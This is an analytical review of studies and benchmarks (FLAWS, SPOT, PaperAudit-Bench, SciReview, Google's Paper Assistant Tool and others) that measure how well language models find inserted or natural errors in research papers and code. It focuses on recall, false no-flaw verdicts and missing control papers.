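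A review can also mention the flaw without any of the measures changing. If the model replaces a complaint about weak baselines with one about the broken inference, the number of soundness comments stays the same, and the score may too. Dycke and Gurevych chose to measure average effects partly because a review can't mention every problem and a reviewer may reasonably prioritize another one. Their results show that breaking the inference had little or no average effect on the reviews. The title's claim that the reviewers "fail to detect" faulty reasoning is somewhat stronger than that result.

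A missed flaw can also have other explanations. Dycke and Gurevych note that they can't separate a failure to find the relevant passages from a failure to see that the reasoning is wrong. They removed the appendices and truncated papers that were too long for a model, so some systems may not have received all the relevant passages.

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier study, instead counted mentions of the flaw. It tested an automatic reviewer that keeps a log of claims, open questions and evidence as it reads. On the earlier study's benchmark of broken inferences, its reviews named 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the strongest rival system.

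Counting mentions of the flaw gives a clearer measure of recall, but it can overstate recall unless each damaged paper is paired with a harmless version. A model whose reviews always complain of overclaiming will appear to catch every planted overclaim. The evaluator can correct for this by counting how often the same complaint appears in reviews of the harmless versions. If reviews mention the flaw for 27% of damaged papers and make the same complaint about 10% of harmless ones, only 17 percentage points can be attributed to the damage.

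### Silence in a review and a stated verdict

The study asked the general-purpose models for a "rigorous, objective, and constructive review" that filled in the conference's form. It didn't ask any of these systems whether the paper had a serious flaw. If a review doesn't mention the broken step, an editor may assume that the step is fine, but the omission isn't a no-flaw verdict. The study provides neither a false no-flaw rate nor a stated confidence to calibrate.

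A model may discuss the flawed part of a paper in its review without having checked it. In *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026), six models wrote 1,445 open-ended reviews of papers in which a figure contradicted the text. They diagnosed the contradiction in only 47 reviews, 37 of which were by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other five models mentioned the flawed element in 55% of their reviews but diagnosed the contradiction in only 0.8%. An author who read such a discussion of the figure could easily believe that the model had compared it with the text.

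Asking for a verdict can produce a very different result. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 approved 77 of 100 research proposals rated highly for soundness, but only one after the researchers inserted severe methodological flaws into them. If approval counts as a no-flaw verdict, the false no-flaw rate is 1%. In a set where half the proposals had such flaws, only about 1.3% of the approved ones would be flawed (1/78). But the inserted flaws were blatant, and the models tested were too lenient towards subtler, naturally occurring ones.

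*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used smaller changes, with the typical edit altering about 2% of a 1,050-word experiment design. Models saw a design from a published paper beside a version with one planted flaw and were asked which was sounder. Anthropic's Opus 5 chose the original in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. The score would probably be higher on unfiltered pairs, because the researchers had removed those that a panel of models found easy. But comparing two designs is easier than reviewing a single paper, because the model can see what changed and the question implies that one design is worse.

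When shown each pair in both orders, the older Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When it was right in just one order, its explanation for that choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, even though it preferred the flawed design in the other order. A single review that leaves out a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the model can't recognise it.

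These comparisons don't isolate the effect of asking directly, because they use different models, texts and flaws. To measure that effect, an evaluator could give one model the same damaged and harmless papers twice, first with an ordinary review prompt and then with a request for a verdict and a probability that the paper has no serious flaw.

### Tests with newer models

No one appears to have repeated the full paired comparison with 2026 models. The study of ProReviewer reused the data but didn't compare damaged with harmless versions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave newer models one clean copy and three damaged copies of each paper, but used the clean copies to count false alarms rather than to measure how each review changed.

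One of the researchers' prompts was a single sentence asking for a referee report. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors planted in 15 astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. When they replaced the sentence with detailed checking instructions, Gemini's rate rose to 37.3% and Opus's to 53.3%, while GPT-5.5's barely changed. Gemini therefore often failed to report errors after the short prompt that it could find with better instructions.

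Many of these errors were in numbers, equations or citations, so the rates don't directly apply to broken inferences. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured faulty reasoning separately. A single prompt detected 36.8% of the planted reasoning errors, while checking the paper passage by passage detected 68.4%. The null result from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how newer models perform, but even the better method missed almost a third of these errors.

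## FLAWS and other tests with errors inserted into research papers

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to quote the passages with the most serious errors in a paper. Each paper contained an error that a language model had inserted to undermine one of the paper's main claims. GPT-5 did best, quoting an affected passage in 39.1% of 713 cases. When it missed the inserted error, it usually quoted other passages instead, so most of its misses weren't claims that the paper had no serious flaw.

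### How a model breaks a paper's claim

Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. All had first appeared online after January 2025, which made it less likely that the models had been trained on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each processed every paper in the same way.

1. The model lists the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it edits one or more passages so that the paper no longer supports the claim. Its instructions call for a mistake that the authors could really have made and that a reader can detect from the text alone.
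3. A fresh copy of the model rejects edits that announce the error or only point out a weakness the paper already had.
4. Another copy rejects errors that it expects a model to find more than about 20% of the time.
5. A program looks for the original passage in the paper's source and rejects the edit if the model misquoted it.
6. A further copy reads the altered paper, knowing that someone has tried to break a claim, and searches for the error. The researchers keep only the errors that it misses.

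One of the papers is about reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's work. Conferences assign papers partly by a score for how well a reviewer's expertise matches a paper, and reviewers can bid for the papers they want. In the original paper, a bid doubles the score. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds 0.1 instead. If the text similarity between reviewer and paper is 0.52, the average in one of the datasets, a bid originally raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52 but now raises it only to 0.36. The altered paper still claims that colluders can get up to 30% of each other's papers. That is hard to believe if bids matter so little, but a reader is unlikely to notice the problem without working out how much a bid changes the score.

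Most of the errors that the models wrote didn't make it into the final set.

| Errors remaining | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the validity check (step 3) | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After the removal of easy errors (step 4) | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After the check for misquotation (step 5) | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After the search (step 6) | 1,560 | 632 |
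| In papers that compiled as PDFs | 1,287 | 468 |
| One random error per paper | 448 | 265 |

In step 6, GPT-5 found 53% of its own remaining errors and Gemini found 47%. The final scores therefore cover only errors that a model had already missed once, and recall on all the errors the models wrote would be higher. Probably few of the misses are cases where a model was right to pass over a harmless edit, because people who checked errors in 59 of the papers judged 53 of Gemini's 59 errors and 57 of GPT-5's 59 to be valid.

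GPT-5 had no clear disadvantage on its own errors, although the selection should hurt it most there, as it probably hurt the critics used to select bugs for CriticGPT's test. GPT-5 found 30.9% of its own errors and 44.0% of Gemini's, a relative drop of 30%. The other models' recall was also lower on GPT-5's errors, by 28% for DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, 26% for Grok 4 and 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may be good at recognising its own kind of error, which would offset the effect of the selection. Scoring was also stricter in step 6 than in the final test, so GPT-5 could get credit in the final test for a near match that hadn't counted in step 6.

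### Credit for quoting the right passage

In the test, each model read the PDF and returned a list of up to ten excerpts, with the most serious error first. The score at k is the share of inserted errors that match at least one of the first k excerpts. The k excerpts all come from one list, not from repeated attempts at the same paper.

An excerpt can match either a passage that the inserting model edited or another passage that the edit made wrong. To compare two passages, Xi and colleagues count the words that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other:

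similarity = 1 − (number of word changes) / (number of words in the longer passage)

An excerpt matches if the similarity is above 0.5, or if a language model judges that the two passages are the same. For example, two 40-word passages that differ in 15 words have a similarity of 0.625, so they match. The program also compares runs of sentences within each passage, so a model can get credit for quoting only part of a passage.

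| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 10 | Median number of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 4 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 4 |

All five models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Much of the difference at k = 10 is explained by the length of the models' lists. GPT-5 led Gemini by only 3.5 percentage points at k = 3 but by 19.3 at k = 10, because Gemini usually stopped after about four excerpts. GPT-5 still came first when Xi and colleagues averaged over all values of k and excluded cases in which a model searched for errors it had inserted itself, although its confidence interval overlapped with DeepSeek's.

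A model gets credit for quoting a matching passage, whatever its reason for quoting it. The instructions tell the judging model not to assess whether the objection is correct. In the paper about collusion, the matching passages include the sentence that states the 30% result. A model that quoted this sentence and objected to the size of the dataset would get credit for finding the altered formula. In practice, this seems to inflate the score only slightly. In 253 cases where two human annotators agreed, they counted 63 errors as found and the automatic score counted 68.

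### Why a low score isn't a false no-flaw rate

Xi and colleagues prompted for "the MOST serious errors", with a maximum of ten excerpts, and didn't mention that there might be none. GPT-5's lists averaged about 8.5 excerpts, so very few can have been empty. Its false no-flaw rate must therefore have been close to zero, as with CriticGPT's forced search, even though it missed 60.9% of the inserted errors. Xi and colleagues didn't check whether its other objections were right.

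Letting the models answer "none" would probably change their recall as well. In 77% of the cases where GPT-5 quoted the inserted error, it ranked another passage first. Some of those higher-ranked passages may contain real flaws that the authors and the conference's reviewers missed. If GPT-5 had reported only its first choice, its recall would have been 9%. An evaluator therefore can't treat recall from a test that requires a list of passages and the false no-flaw rate from a test that allows "none" as measurements of the same behaviour.

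Xi and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7 but replaced it because it "frequently failed to detect any errors". This may mean that the model returned empty lists, in which case they discarded the no-flaw verdicts that an evaluator would need to count. It may also mean that the model kept quoting the wrong passages, which would be ordinary misses.

Measuring a false no-flaw rate with these papers would take two changes. The evaluator would have to ask the model whether each paper has a serious error, say that "none" is an acceptable answer, and request a probability that there is none. The evaluator would also have to give the model the original papers, with the same prompt, as controls. If the model answered "none" for 45% of the altered papers and 60% of the originals, then in an equal mix of the two, 43% of the papers it cleared would be altered, only slightly below the 50% expected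 by chance. The originals may have flaws of their own, but the altered versions keep most of them, so a difference between the two rates would still show whether the model responds to the inserted error.

### Newer tests and their missing controls

Four tests from 2026 inserted errors in other ways, but none measured a false no-flaw rate either. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) put many errors into each paper. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared complete review systems on papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. Experts inserted the errors for *SciReview* (2026), a benchmark presented at ICML. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) inserted contradictions of varying importance.

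| Test | Who wrote the errors | Unaltered papers | "None" as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 | Not used | Not offered in the prompt |
| Tu and colleagues | Eight language models | Not used in the error-detection scores | Penalised when training small detectors |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Used only in a separate count of comments | Possible, but not scored |
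| *SciReview* | Experts in each field | Not used, as every text has inserted errors | Always wrong |
| Teo and colleagues | A language model | Used only to test the automatic judge | Not requested, as the systems write ordinary reviews |

*PaperAudit-Bench* contains 220 conference papers with an average of more than ten inserted errors each. In a single pass, GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors, the highest share of any model tested. It averaged 62% when it went through each paper section by section, with a summary of the whole paper. A paper with ten errors is a poor test of no-flaw verdicts, because a model gives that verdict only if it misses all ten. A model with an independent 50% chance of catching each error would miss all ten in one paper out of 1,024 on average.

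Tu and colleagues also trained smaller models to detect errors. They subtracted 0.8 from the reward for an empty reply and 0.5 for a reply in the wrong format. The training examples were sections with inserted errors, so an empty reply was always a mistake. But a model trained this way may learn to find fault with everything. Its developers would need to add sound sections and reward it for reporting no flaws in them before anyone could use its no-flaw verdicts.

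Nguyen and colleagues report the highest recall of the five tests. GPT-5.5 caught 71.6% of the errors with OpenAIReview, a system that checks each passage against a running summary of the paper, and 59.8% with a single prompt. Its recall for reasoning errors rose from 60% to 70%, a much smaller gain than the near doubling they report in their introduction. The combined comments of six models caught 83.3% of all the errors, still missing one in six.

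In a separate part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues compared highly regarded conference papers with weak ones. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 15.8 comments on the strong papers and 22.2 on the weak ones. When a strong paper was paired with a weak one, the weak paper drew more comments about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. With Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheaper model, the averages were 2.2 and 6.8, and the rate was 80%. An evaluator could treat a comment count below some cutoff as a kind of no-flaw verdict, but would need to check how often papers with a serious error fall below it. Many might with Grok 4.1 Fast, since it caught only 52.6% of the inserted errors.

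*SciReview* also measured recall under a strict rule that disqualified a whole run for a single false alarm. The rule cut GPT-5.4's average recall from 62%, the highest of any model, to 10%, a loss of five sixths. Gemini 3.1 Pro still had 45%, a loss of at most about a quarter, since its recall without the rule was no higher than 62%. A ranking by recall alone would therefore favour a model whose objections are much harder to use. The strict rule still doesn't test a no-flaw verdict, because a run that reports nothing also has zero recall. If *SciReview* added sound texts, a model could get credit for correctly reporting no flaws in them.

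### What makes inserted errors easier to find

An inserted error may be easy to spot because it reads badly or clashes with the text around it. Teo and colleagues inserted 1,164 contradictions into 257 conference papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro first mapped how each paper's claims, evidence and methods support one another. A language model then wrote contradictions at different distances from the main claims, with distance zero meaning that the error contradicts a main claim directly. Human raters read 50 of the contradictions and judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences and that 8% sounded obviously machine-written.

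The researchers' review system reads a paper three times before it writes a review. It caught more than 70% of the contradictions at distance zero at least once in four reviews, about four times as many as the next best system. A simpler system also improved considerably when it used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, so some of this advantage came from the model.

Performance was much worse on real mistakes. Teo and colleagues ran the systems on papers whose authors had withdrawn them from an online archive and explained why in a comment. Teo and colleagues' own system named the authors' reason in 16.1% of cases, and either that reason or a similar concern in 26.1%. The other systems reached at most 9.0% and 18.5%.

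These figures exaggerate the effect of using artificial errors. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while Teo and colleagues had designed their system for machine-learning papers. The authors' comments could also be too vague to match. For example, one comment was only that Lemma 9 had a flaw. The system's review included doubts about whether Lemma 9 was correct and singled out its algorithm, but the judging model didn't count this as an exact match. Even so, the more lenient score is far below the 70% for contradictions of main claims.

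There is also reason to expect a gap even when an inserted error is well written, because whoever inserts it usually changes only a few sentences of the paper. In the collusion paper, the formula now adds 0.1 for a bid, but the results still come from experiments in which a bid doubled the score. A model can notice that the formula and the results are inconsistent without knowing which is right. If the experiments had really used the weaker bonus, their results would have been different and the text would have described them correctly. An author's own mistaken assumption often shapes the experiments, the tables and the conclusion consistently, so a reader has to question the assumption itself to find the mistake.

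The recall figures from Nguyen and colleagues fit this explanation. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 83.3% of false claims and 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis, but only 47.3% of small changes to mathematics, such as a flipped sign. A false sentence often conflicts with others nearby, while a reader may have to redo a calculation to notice a wrong sign. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that models may write errors that are easy for models to detect. The models that generate and filter the errors could miss the same kinds of errors as the reviewers, and the test would then leave those errors out.

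Inserted errors that read awkwardly can make a no-flaw verdict look safer than it is, because they are easier to catch. Suppose a third of the inserted errors read awkwardly, and a model catches 90% of those but only half of the smooth ones. Its measured recall is 63%. If it answers "none" whenever it misses an error, its measured false no-flaw rate is 37%, but its rate for smooth errors is 50%. Anyone who applied the measured rate to papers whose errors all read smoothly would be too confident in every no-flaw verdict.

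Other features of these tests lower recall. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their inserted errors, 33 were valid, two weren't errors and five were ambiguous. If the reviewers ignored all the invalid and ambiguous ones and the sample was typical, the 71.6% would correspond to 87% of the valid errors. Filtering for difficulty also lowers recall. In *PaperAudit-Bench*, GPT-5's errors were the easiest to find on average. In *FLAWS*, where GPT-5 had first rejected four fifths of its own errors as too easy, they were harder to find than Gemini's. A filter this severe could make recall lower in *FLAWS* than on natural errors. The withdrawn papers are some evidence against that, but they aren't conclusive.

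To make inserted errors more realistic, evaluators can have people rate how smoothly each insertion reads, then report recall separately for the smooth ones. They can also add harmless machine-written edits to the control papers, as in the paired reviews, so that awkward wording doesn't reveal which papers are flawed. In a prose argument, they can replace a true premise with a false one and rewrite the later steps to follow from it, so that the model can't find the flaw by looking for two sentences that contradict each other. This is harder with experiments, because someone would have to rerun them with the mistake in place. Evaluators who can't do that have to use papers whose authors made the mistake themselves, as the SPOT benchmark does.

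## SPOT and the errors that authors admitted

SPOT is a collection of 83 research papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors have acknowledged. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used it to test ten language models, and the best of them found about a fifth of the errors in a single reading. The errors were in the original papers, so a model can't find them by looking for edits that clash with the surrounding text. But SPOT includes only errors that someone noticed and the authors admitted, and nobody knows how many others the papers contain.

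### How the errors were selected

Son and colleagues started with a dataset of 14,000 papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, along with their comments explaining why. They also used PubPeer, a website where people discuss problems in published papers, often anonymously. GPT-4o kept only the comments that pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table, which left 1,855 withdrawn papers and 25,378 PubPeer entries. It then removed errors that a reader could detect only with outside material, such as an image that also appears in another paper. The researchers also removed older papers, which models might have seen in training, leaving 58 withdrawn papers and 215 PubPeer entries.

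From these, they kept the errors that the authors had acknowledged by withdrawing the paper or replying on PubPeer. Two groups of annotators then checked that each error was visible in the archived version.

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Incorrect equation or proof | 37 |
| Reused or manipulated image | 27 |
| Values that disagree between text, tables and figures | 18 |
| Misused statistic or unsuitable test | 4 |
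| Mislabelled or incorrect material | 3 |
| Missing control or misreported procedure | 2 |

One of the papers estimates how much carbon dioxide warms the climate. It uses the formula F = 5.35 ln(C/C₀), where C₀ and C are the concentrations before and after an increase, but the author took logarithms to base 10 instead of natural ones. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, F should be 3.7 watts per square metre, but the mistake gives 1.6. The paper's temperature estimates are consistent with the mistaken value, so a reader has to redo the calculation to find the error.

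SPOT probably has too few errors of omission, because each comment had to point to a place in the paper and a missing argument isn't on any particular page. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no system caught were all deletions of information. If natural omissions are as hard to notice as these deletions, recall on SPOT overstates how well models find natural flaws in general.

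Many of SPOT's errors also aren't serious enough to make a no-flaw verdict wrong. Authors retracted their papers over 32 of the 91 errors and corrected the other 59. In one chemistry paper, the authors had mislabelled several samples without affecting their conclusions. Son and colleagues also judged that correcting the logarithm doesn't overturn the climate paper's broader argument that warming will be limited. They prompted models to report only flaws that directly undermine a paper's validity, so a model that followed this instruction and ignored the mislabelled samples would get no credit. An evaluator testing no-flaw verdicts should start with the 32 errors that led to retractions.

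### Objections that aren't on the list

Each model received a whole paper, including figures, and had to return every error with its location and a description. An objection counted as correct only if its location matched that of a listed error and GPT-4.1 judged that the two descriptions referred to the same mistake. Every other objection counted as a false alarm, including objections to genuine errors that weren't on the list. Besides recall, Son and colleagues calculated precision, the share of a model's objections that counted as correct.

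SPOT defends this way of counting by closely examining the models' objections to five papers, and reports only one genuine error that was not on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed a surface area given in square centimetres per gram that should have been in square metres per gram, a 10,000-fold difference.

The climate paper suggests that SPOT's list of errors is incomplete. OpenAI's o3 found the wrong logarithm and made five other objections. One was that the author had confused the few years that a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air with the centuries that a raised concentration takes to subside. This is a well-known mistake, and o3 was right to object to it, but all five objections would be false alarms under SPOT's rule. SPOT's precision figures are therefore too low by an unknown amount. Its recall figures don't have this problem, because they depend only on the listed errors.

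### What the 2025 models found

Each model read each paper eight times. In the table, pass@1 is the share of listed errors that a model identifies in a single run, and pass@4 is the share it identifies in at least one of four runs.

| Model | Precision | Recall | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.1% | 21.1% | 18.4% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1% | 10.1% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 3.0% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 18.6% |
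| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.3% |

Recall and pass@1 both describe a single run, so by these definitions they should be about equal. They may differ because the researchers averaged them differently. For o3, pass@4 is about twice pass@1, so separate runs found partly different errors.

The overall scores combine very different abilities. On equations and proofs, o3 had a pass@4 of 62.6%, but it found none of the reused or manipulated images in any run. GPT-4.1 did better on images (44.4%) than on equations and proofs (less than 5%). A measure of how well o3 checks arguments should exclude the images, which account for 30% of SPOT's errors.

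For 36 of the errors, none in equations or proofs, Son and colleagues also tried giving the models only the page containing the error instead of the whole paper. Gemini's recall rose by 13.5 percentage points and o3's by 8.5. Asking about one page at a time might therefore make a model's no-flaw verdicts more reliable, but it wouldn't help with errors that span several sections, which the researchers left out of this comparison.

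One of the withdrawn papers, in algebraic geometry, had a gap in the arguments for two theorems, which invalidated most of its results. The objections from o3 and Gemini were only to Section 3, the one part the gap didn't affect, and they were wrong. o3's objection was that the paper had misquoted a standard result, the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, but the paper's version was correct. Gemini's objection derived a contradiction from a false claim about one of the quantities in the calculation. An author who found these objections mistaken might trust the paper more, even though neither model had commented on the two theorems.

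### "Confidence" without asking the models

Son and colleagues report that the models' confidence was uniformly low and only weakly related to pass@4. They refer to it as "self-estimated" confidence, but they didn't ask the models how confident they were. They calculated it from the number of runs in which a model found a listed error. If a model found the error in c of its eight runs, its confidence for K attempts is

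p = 1 − C(8 − c, K) / C(8, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K runs from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of K runs in which every run missed the error. For an error that the model found in two of the eight runs, p is 25% when K is 1 and 79% when K is 4. Son and colleagues then averaged p over the errors.

This average is also the standard estimate of pass@K. If the researchers used K = 4 for confidence, confidence should match pass@4 almost exactly, because both are calculated from the same runs. If they used K = 1, confidence would usually be lower than pass@4, because four attempts find more errors than one. Their appendix doesn't specify which K they used for the comparison. The weak relation they report is hard to interpret under either choice, and it isn't evidence about whether the models can estimate their own reliability.

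The measure also can't be used on a new paper, since calculating it requires a list of the paper's errors. Nor does it directly measure confidence that a paper has no errors. Suppose a model reads a flawed paper eight times and answers each time that it is 99% sure the paper is sound. Its "confidence" by this measure is zero because it never found the error. A reader might therefore take the low figures as a sign of caution when the models were in fact overconfident.

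### Whether the models could answer "none"

The models could report that a paper had no errors. They had to set a field called "has_error" to true or false in their replies, and were asked to explain why they "flagged (or did not flag)" any flaw. But the published results include only precision, recall and pass@K, so they don't show how often a model answered false.

At least once, a model gave a false no-flaw verdict. Another withdrawn paper in algebraic geometry contained an accidental assumption that made one of its theorems less general than claimed. When Son and colleagues first converted the paper to text, the software garbled some of the formulas, and both o3 and Gemini reported the garbled formulas as errors. After the researchers fixed the conversion, o3 claimed that the paper had no errors. Gemini pointed out a hidden assumption in the affected theorem, but the researchers considered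 this fair feedback on the writing and not an error.

A rough calculation suggests that o3 may have given this answer fairly often. It found 17 to 19 of the listed errors per run, which at 6.1% precision implies about 270 to 315 objections, or three to four per paper. Son and colleagues print four complete lists of o3's objections, which have three, six, six and seven entries. If most of its lists were that long, quite a few others must have been empty or nearly so. But the printed lists may be unusually long, and some replies may have failed or been cut off. The researchers counted those replies as misses, but an evaluator of no-flaw verdicts would have to record them separately, because an incomplete reply isn't a verdict.

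Counting the replies with "has_error" set to false would give a false no-flaw rate without any new runs. Every paper in SPOT has an error, so an evaluator would need controls to interpret that rate. Corrected versions, where they exist, are natural candidates because they differ from the originals mainly in the correction, much like the paired papers in Dycke and Gurevych's study. But a corrected version may not be a clean control, because it may have other errors. The climate paper would still contain a confusion between the two timescales after its author had fixed the logarithm.

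### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

A year after SPOT appeared, a newer model did much better on some of its errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's 26 mathematics and computer science papers. The model found 16 of the errors (55.2%) in a single call. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model in several steps, found 26 of them (89.7%).

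1. One model divides the paper into segments, which can overlap, and gives the more difficult segments more computing time.
2. Other models check one segment each, with the full paper available for reference.
3. A final model combines their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to catch invented papers or theorems.

Jayaram and colleagues put these results in a table below SPOT's best score of 21.1%, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT's errors, including errors in the images that o3 couldn't assess. The graders also differed. SPOT's required a matching location, while Google's accepted any description logically equivalent to the listed error, and one of the researchers checked its decisions. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers aren't directly comparable.

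| System | Errors tested | Grader | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one run | All 91 | SPOT's | 21.1% |
| o3, one run | 37 in equations and proofs | SPOT's | 33.6% |
| o3, four runs combined | 37 in equations and proofs | SPOT's | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call | 29 in equations and proofs | Google's | 55.2% |
| Paper Assistant Tool | 29 in equations and proofs | Google's | 89.7% |

The closest comparison for the single call is o3's 33.6%. The tool calls the model many times, so 62.6% is a closer comparison for it, though the detailed results in SPOT's appendix give that figure as 67.5%. The more lenient grader also favours Google's systems in these comparisons, so the true improvement is probably smaller than either gap. However, anyone using four runs of o3 would have to read four lists of objections, while the tool produces one report.

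Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage over the 2025 models. Son and colleagues chose recent papers so that models' training data wouldn't cover the errors, but a 2026 model's training data could have included the withdrawal notices or SPOT itself. The tool's final step could also find a withdrawal notice by searching the web. Jayaram and colleagues don't discuss either possibility.

The comparison between the single call and the tool is more informative, because both used the same model, papers and grader. In one paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim that certain maps are completely contractive, which means roughly that they never increase the size of what they are applied to, even when applied to each entry of a matrix. The tool constructed a counterexample to the claim, which invalidated the paper's main theorem. A model checking an argument in prose can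 similarly look for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, such as a strong bridge that nobody has inspected.

### What high recall implies about no-flaw verdicts

Jayaram and colleagues don't report how often either system found nothing wrong with a paper, but their results limit how many papers each system could have wrongly cleared. A system wrongly clears a paper only if it misses every listed error in it. The tool missed three errors, so it could have wrongly cleared at most three of the 26 papers, or 11.5%. The single call missed 13 errors, so it could have wrongly cleared at most half of the papers. For o3 on all of SPOT, the limit is nearly 90% of papers, which is too high to be useful. The tool's limit is also rough, because with 29 errors the 95% interval for its recall extends from about 74% to 96%.

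A low false no-flaw rate is reassuring only if the tool also clears a good share of sound papers. Jayaram and colleagues didn't test it on any sound papers, and they give no false alarm rate for SPOT. They claim that a single call on each new arXiv submission would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers before submission. This assumes the papers' authors would have recognised the correct objection among any mistaken ones.

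Some evidence on false alarms comes from two computer science conferences, where an earlier version of the tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers for their authors before the submission deadline. In a survey, 55.8% of respondents at STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, and 64.8% at ICML described the feedback as mostly or entirely grounded in fact. One of the most common complaints was that the tool wrongly called a proof or argument incorrect. The number of authors who responded was less than a fifth of the number of papers, and those who did may have been unusually satisfied or unusually annoyed. The survey also doesn't show how many errors the tool missed.

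## How often the verdict changes when the same question is asked again

A language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same text can end in different verdicts. The security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 the same prompt and the same code, about 3,300 lines from Linux, 100 times (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, May 2025). The code had a serious bug that he had already found by hand. o3 named the bug in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and he counted the remaining 28 reports as false. These counts total 102, so he may have miscounted, or some runs may have produced more than one report.

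This was a natural flaw and o3 was allowed to report no bugs, so the test gives a false no-flaw rate of about 66% for this bug. The prompt may have raised that rate, because Heelan told o3 to prefer reporting no bugs over reporting false ones. He hadn't yet tested the effect of that instruction.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. The gap between o3's 8 and Sonnet 3.7's 3 is small enough to be chance. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the bug in only 1 of 100 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on SPOT's equation and proof errors suggest that newer models are considerably stronger, but nobody seems to have repeated Heelan's test with one.

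If ten people had each run Heelan's first prompt once, six or seven of them would have received a no-flaw verdict on code with a serious bug. One person who ran it ten times would have had only about a 1.6% chance (0.66¹⁰) of getting that verdict every time, but would have had to check three or four false reports for every true one.

The 100 runs give a fairly precise estimate of how often o3 wrongly reports no flaw in code with this bug, with a 95% interval of 56% to 75%. They can't show how often it would make the same mistake with a different bug.

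### An audit whose runs always agreed

Runs agreed far more often in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. GPT-6 Astra examined 24 models three times each, all with a planted flaw, and 8 clean models were mixed in. The prompt didn't mention planted flaws. Astra found the flaw in all three runs for 23 of the flawed models and in no run for the other one, whose flaw was the small reversed effect.

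The repeats therefore added nothing to what one run per model would have shown. The standard correction for this is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per text (here, per audited model) and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same text. If ρ is 0, every run counts in full. In the audit ρ was 1, so the 72 runs were worth 72/3 = 24, and the 95% interval for recall is 80% to 99%. Treating all 72 as independent would have given about 88% to 99%. Even at a ρ of 0.5, an unlimited number of runs on 24 texts would be worth only 48 independent ones.

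The researchers chose this correction, the flaws, the prompts and the judging rules before the first run. Their test of recall required the lower end of the interval to be above 50%, and it was. They also expected at most 10% of Astra's reported problems to fail an automatic check, but 60% failed. Most of the failures were real features of the audited model that were smaller than the researchers' threshold for a problem.

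The prompt allowed an empty list of problems, which counted as a no-flaw verdict. Astra gave this verdict in only 3 of its 24 runs on clean models (12.5%). It named the planted flaw in 69 of its 72 runs on flawed models, so at most 3 of those runs (4.2%) ended in a false no-flaw verdict. In an equal mix of clean and flawed models, up to a quarter of its no-flaw verdicts would be wrong (4.2 / (4.2 + 12.5)).

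That estimate is rough because all the possible false verdicts come from a single audited model. Some of the problems Astra reported in clean models may also have been real. In 6 of the 24 runs on clean models, the first problem Astra listed passed the automatic check.

### What repeated no-flaw verdicts are worth

Suppose a model has a false no-flaw rate of s, and someone runs it k times on a flawed text. If the runs are independent and all flawed texts are equally hard, the chance that every run clears the text is

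sᵏ

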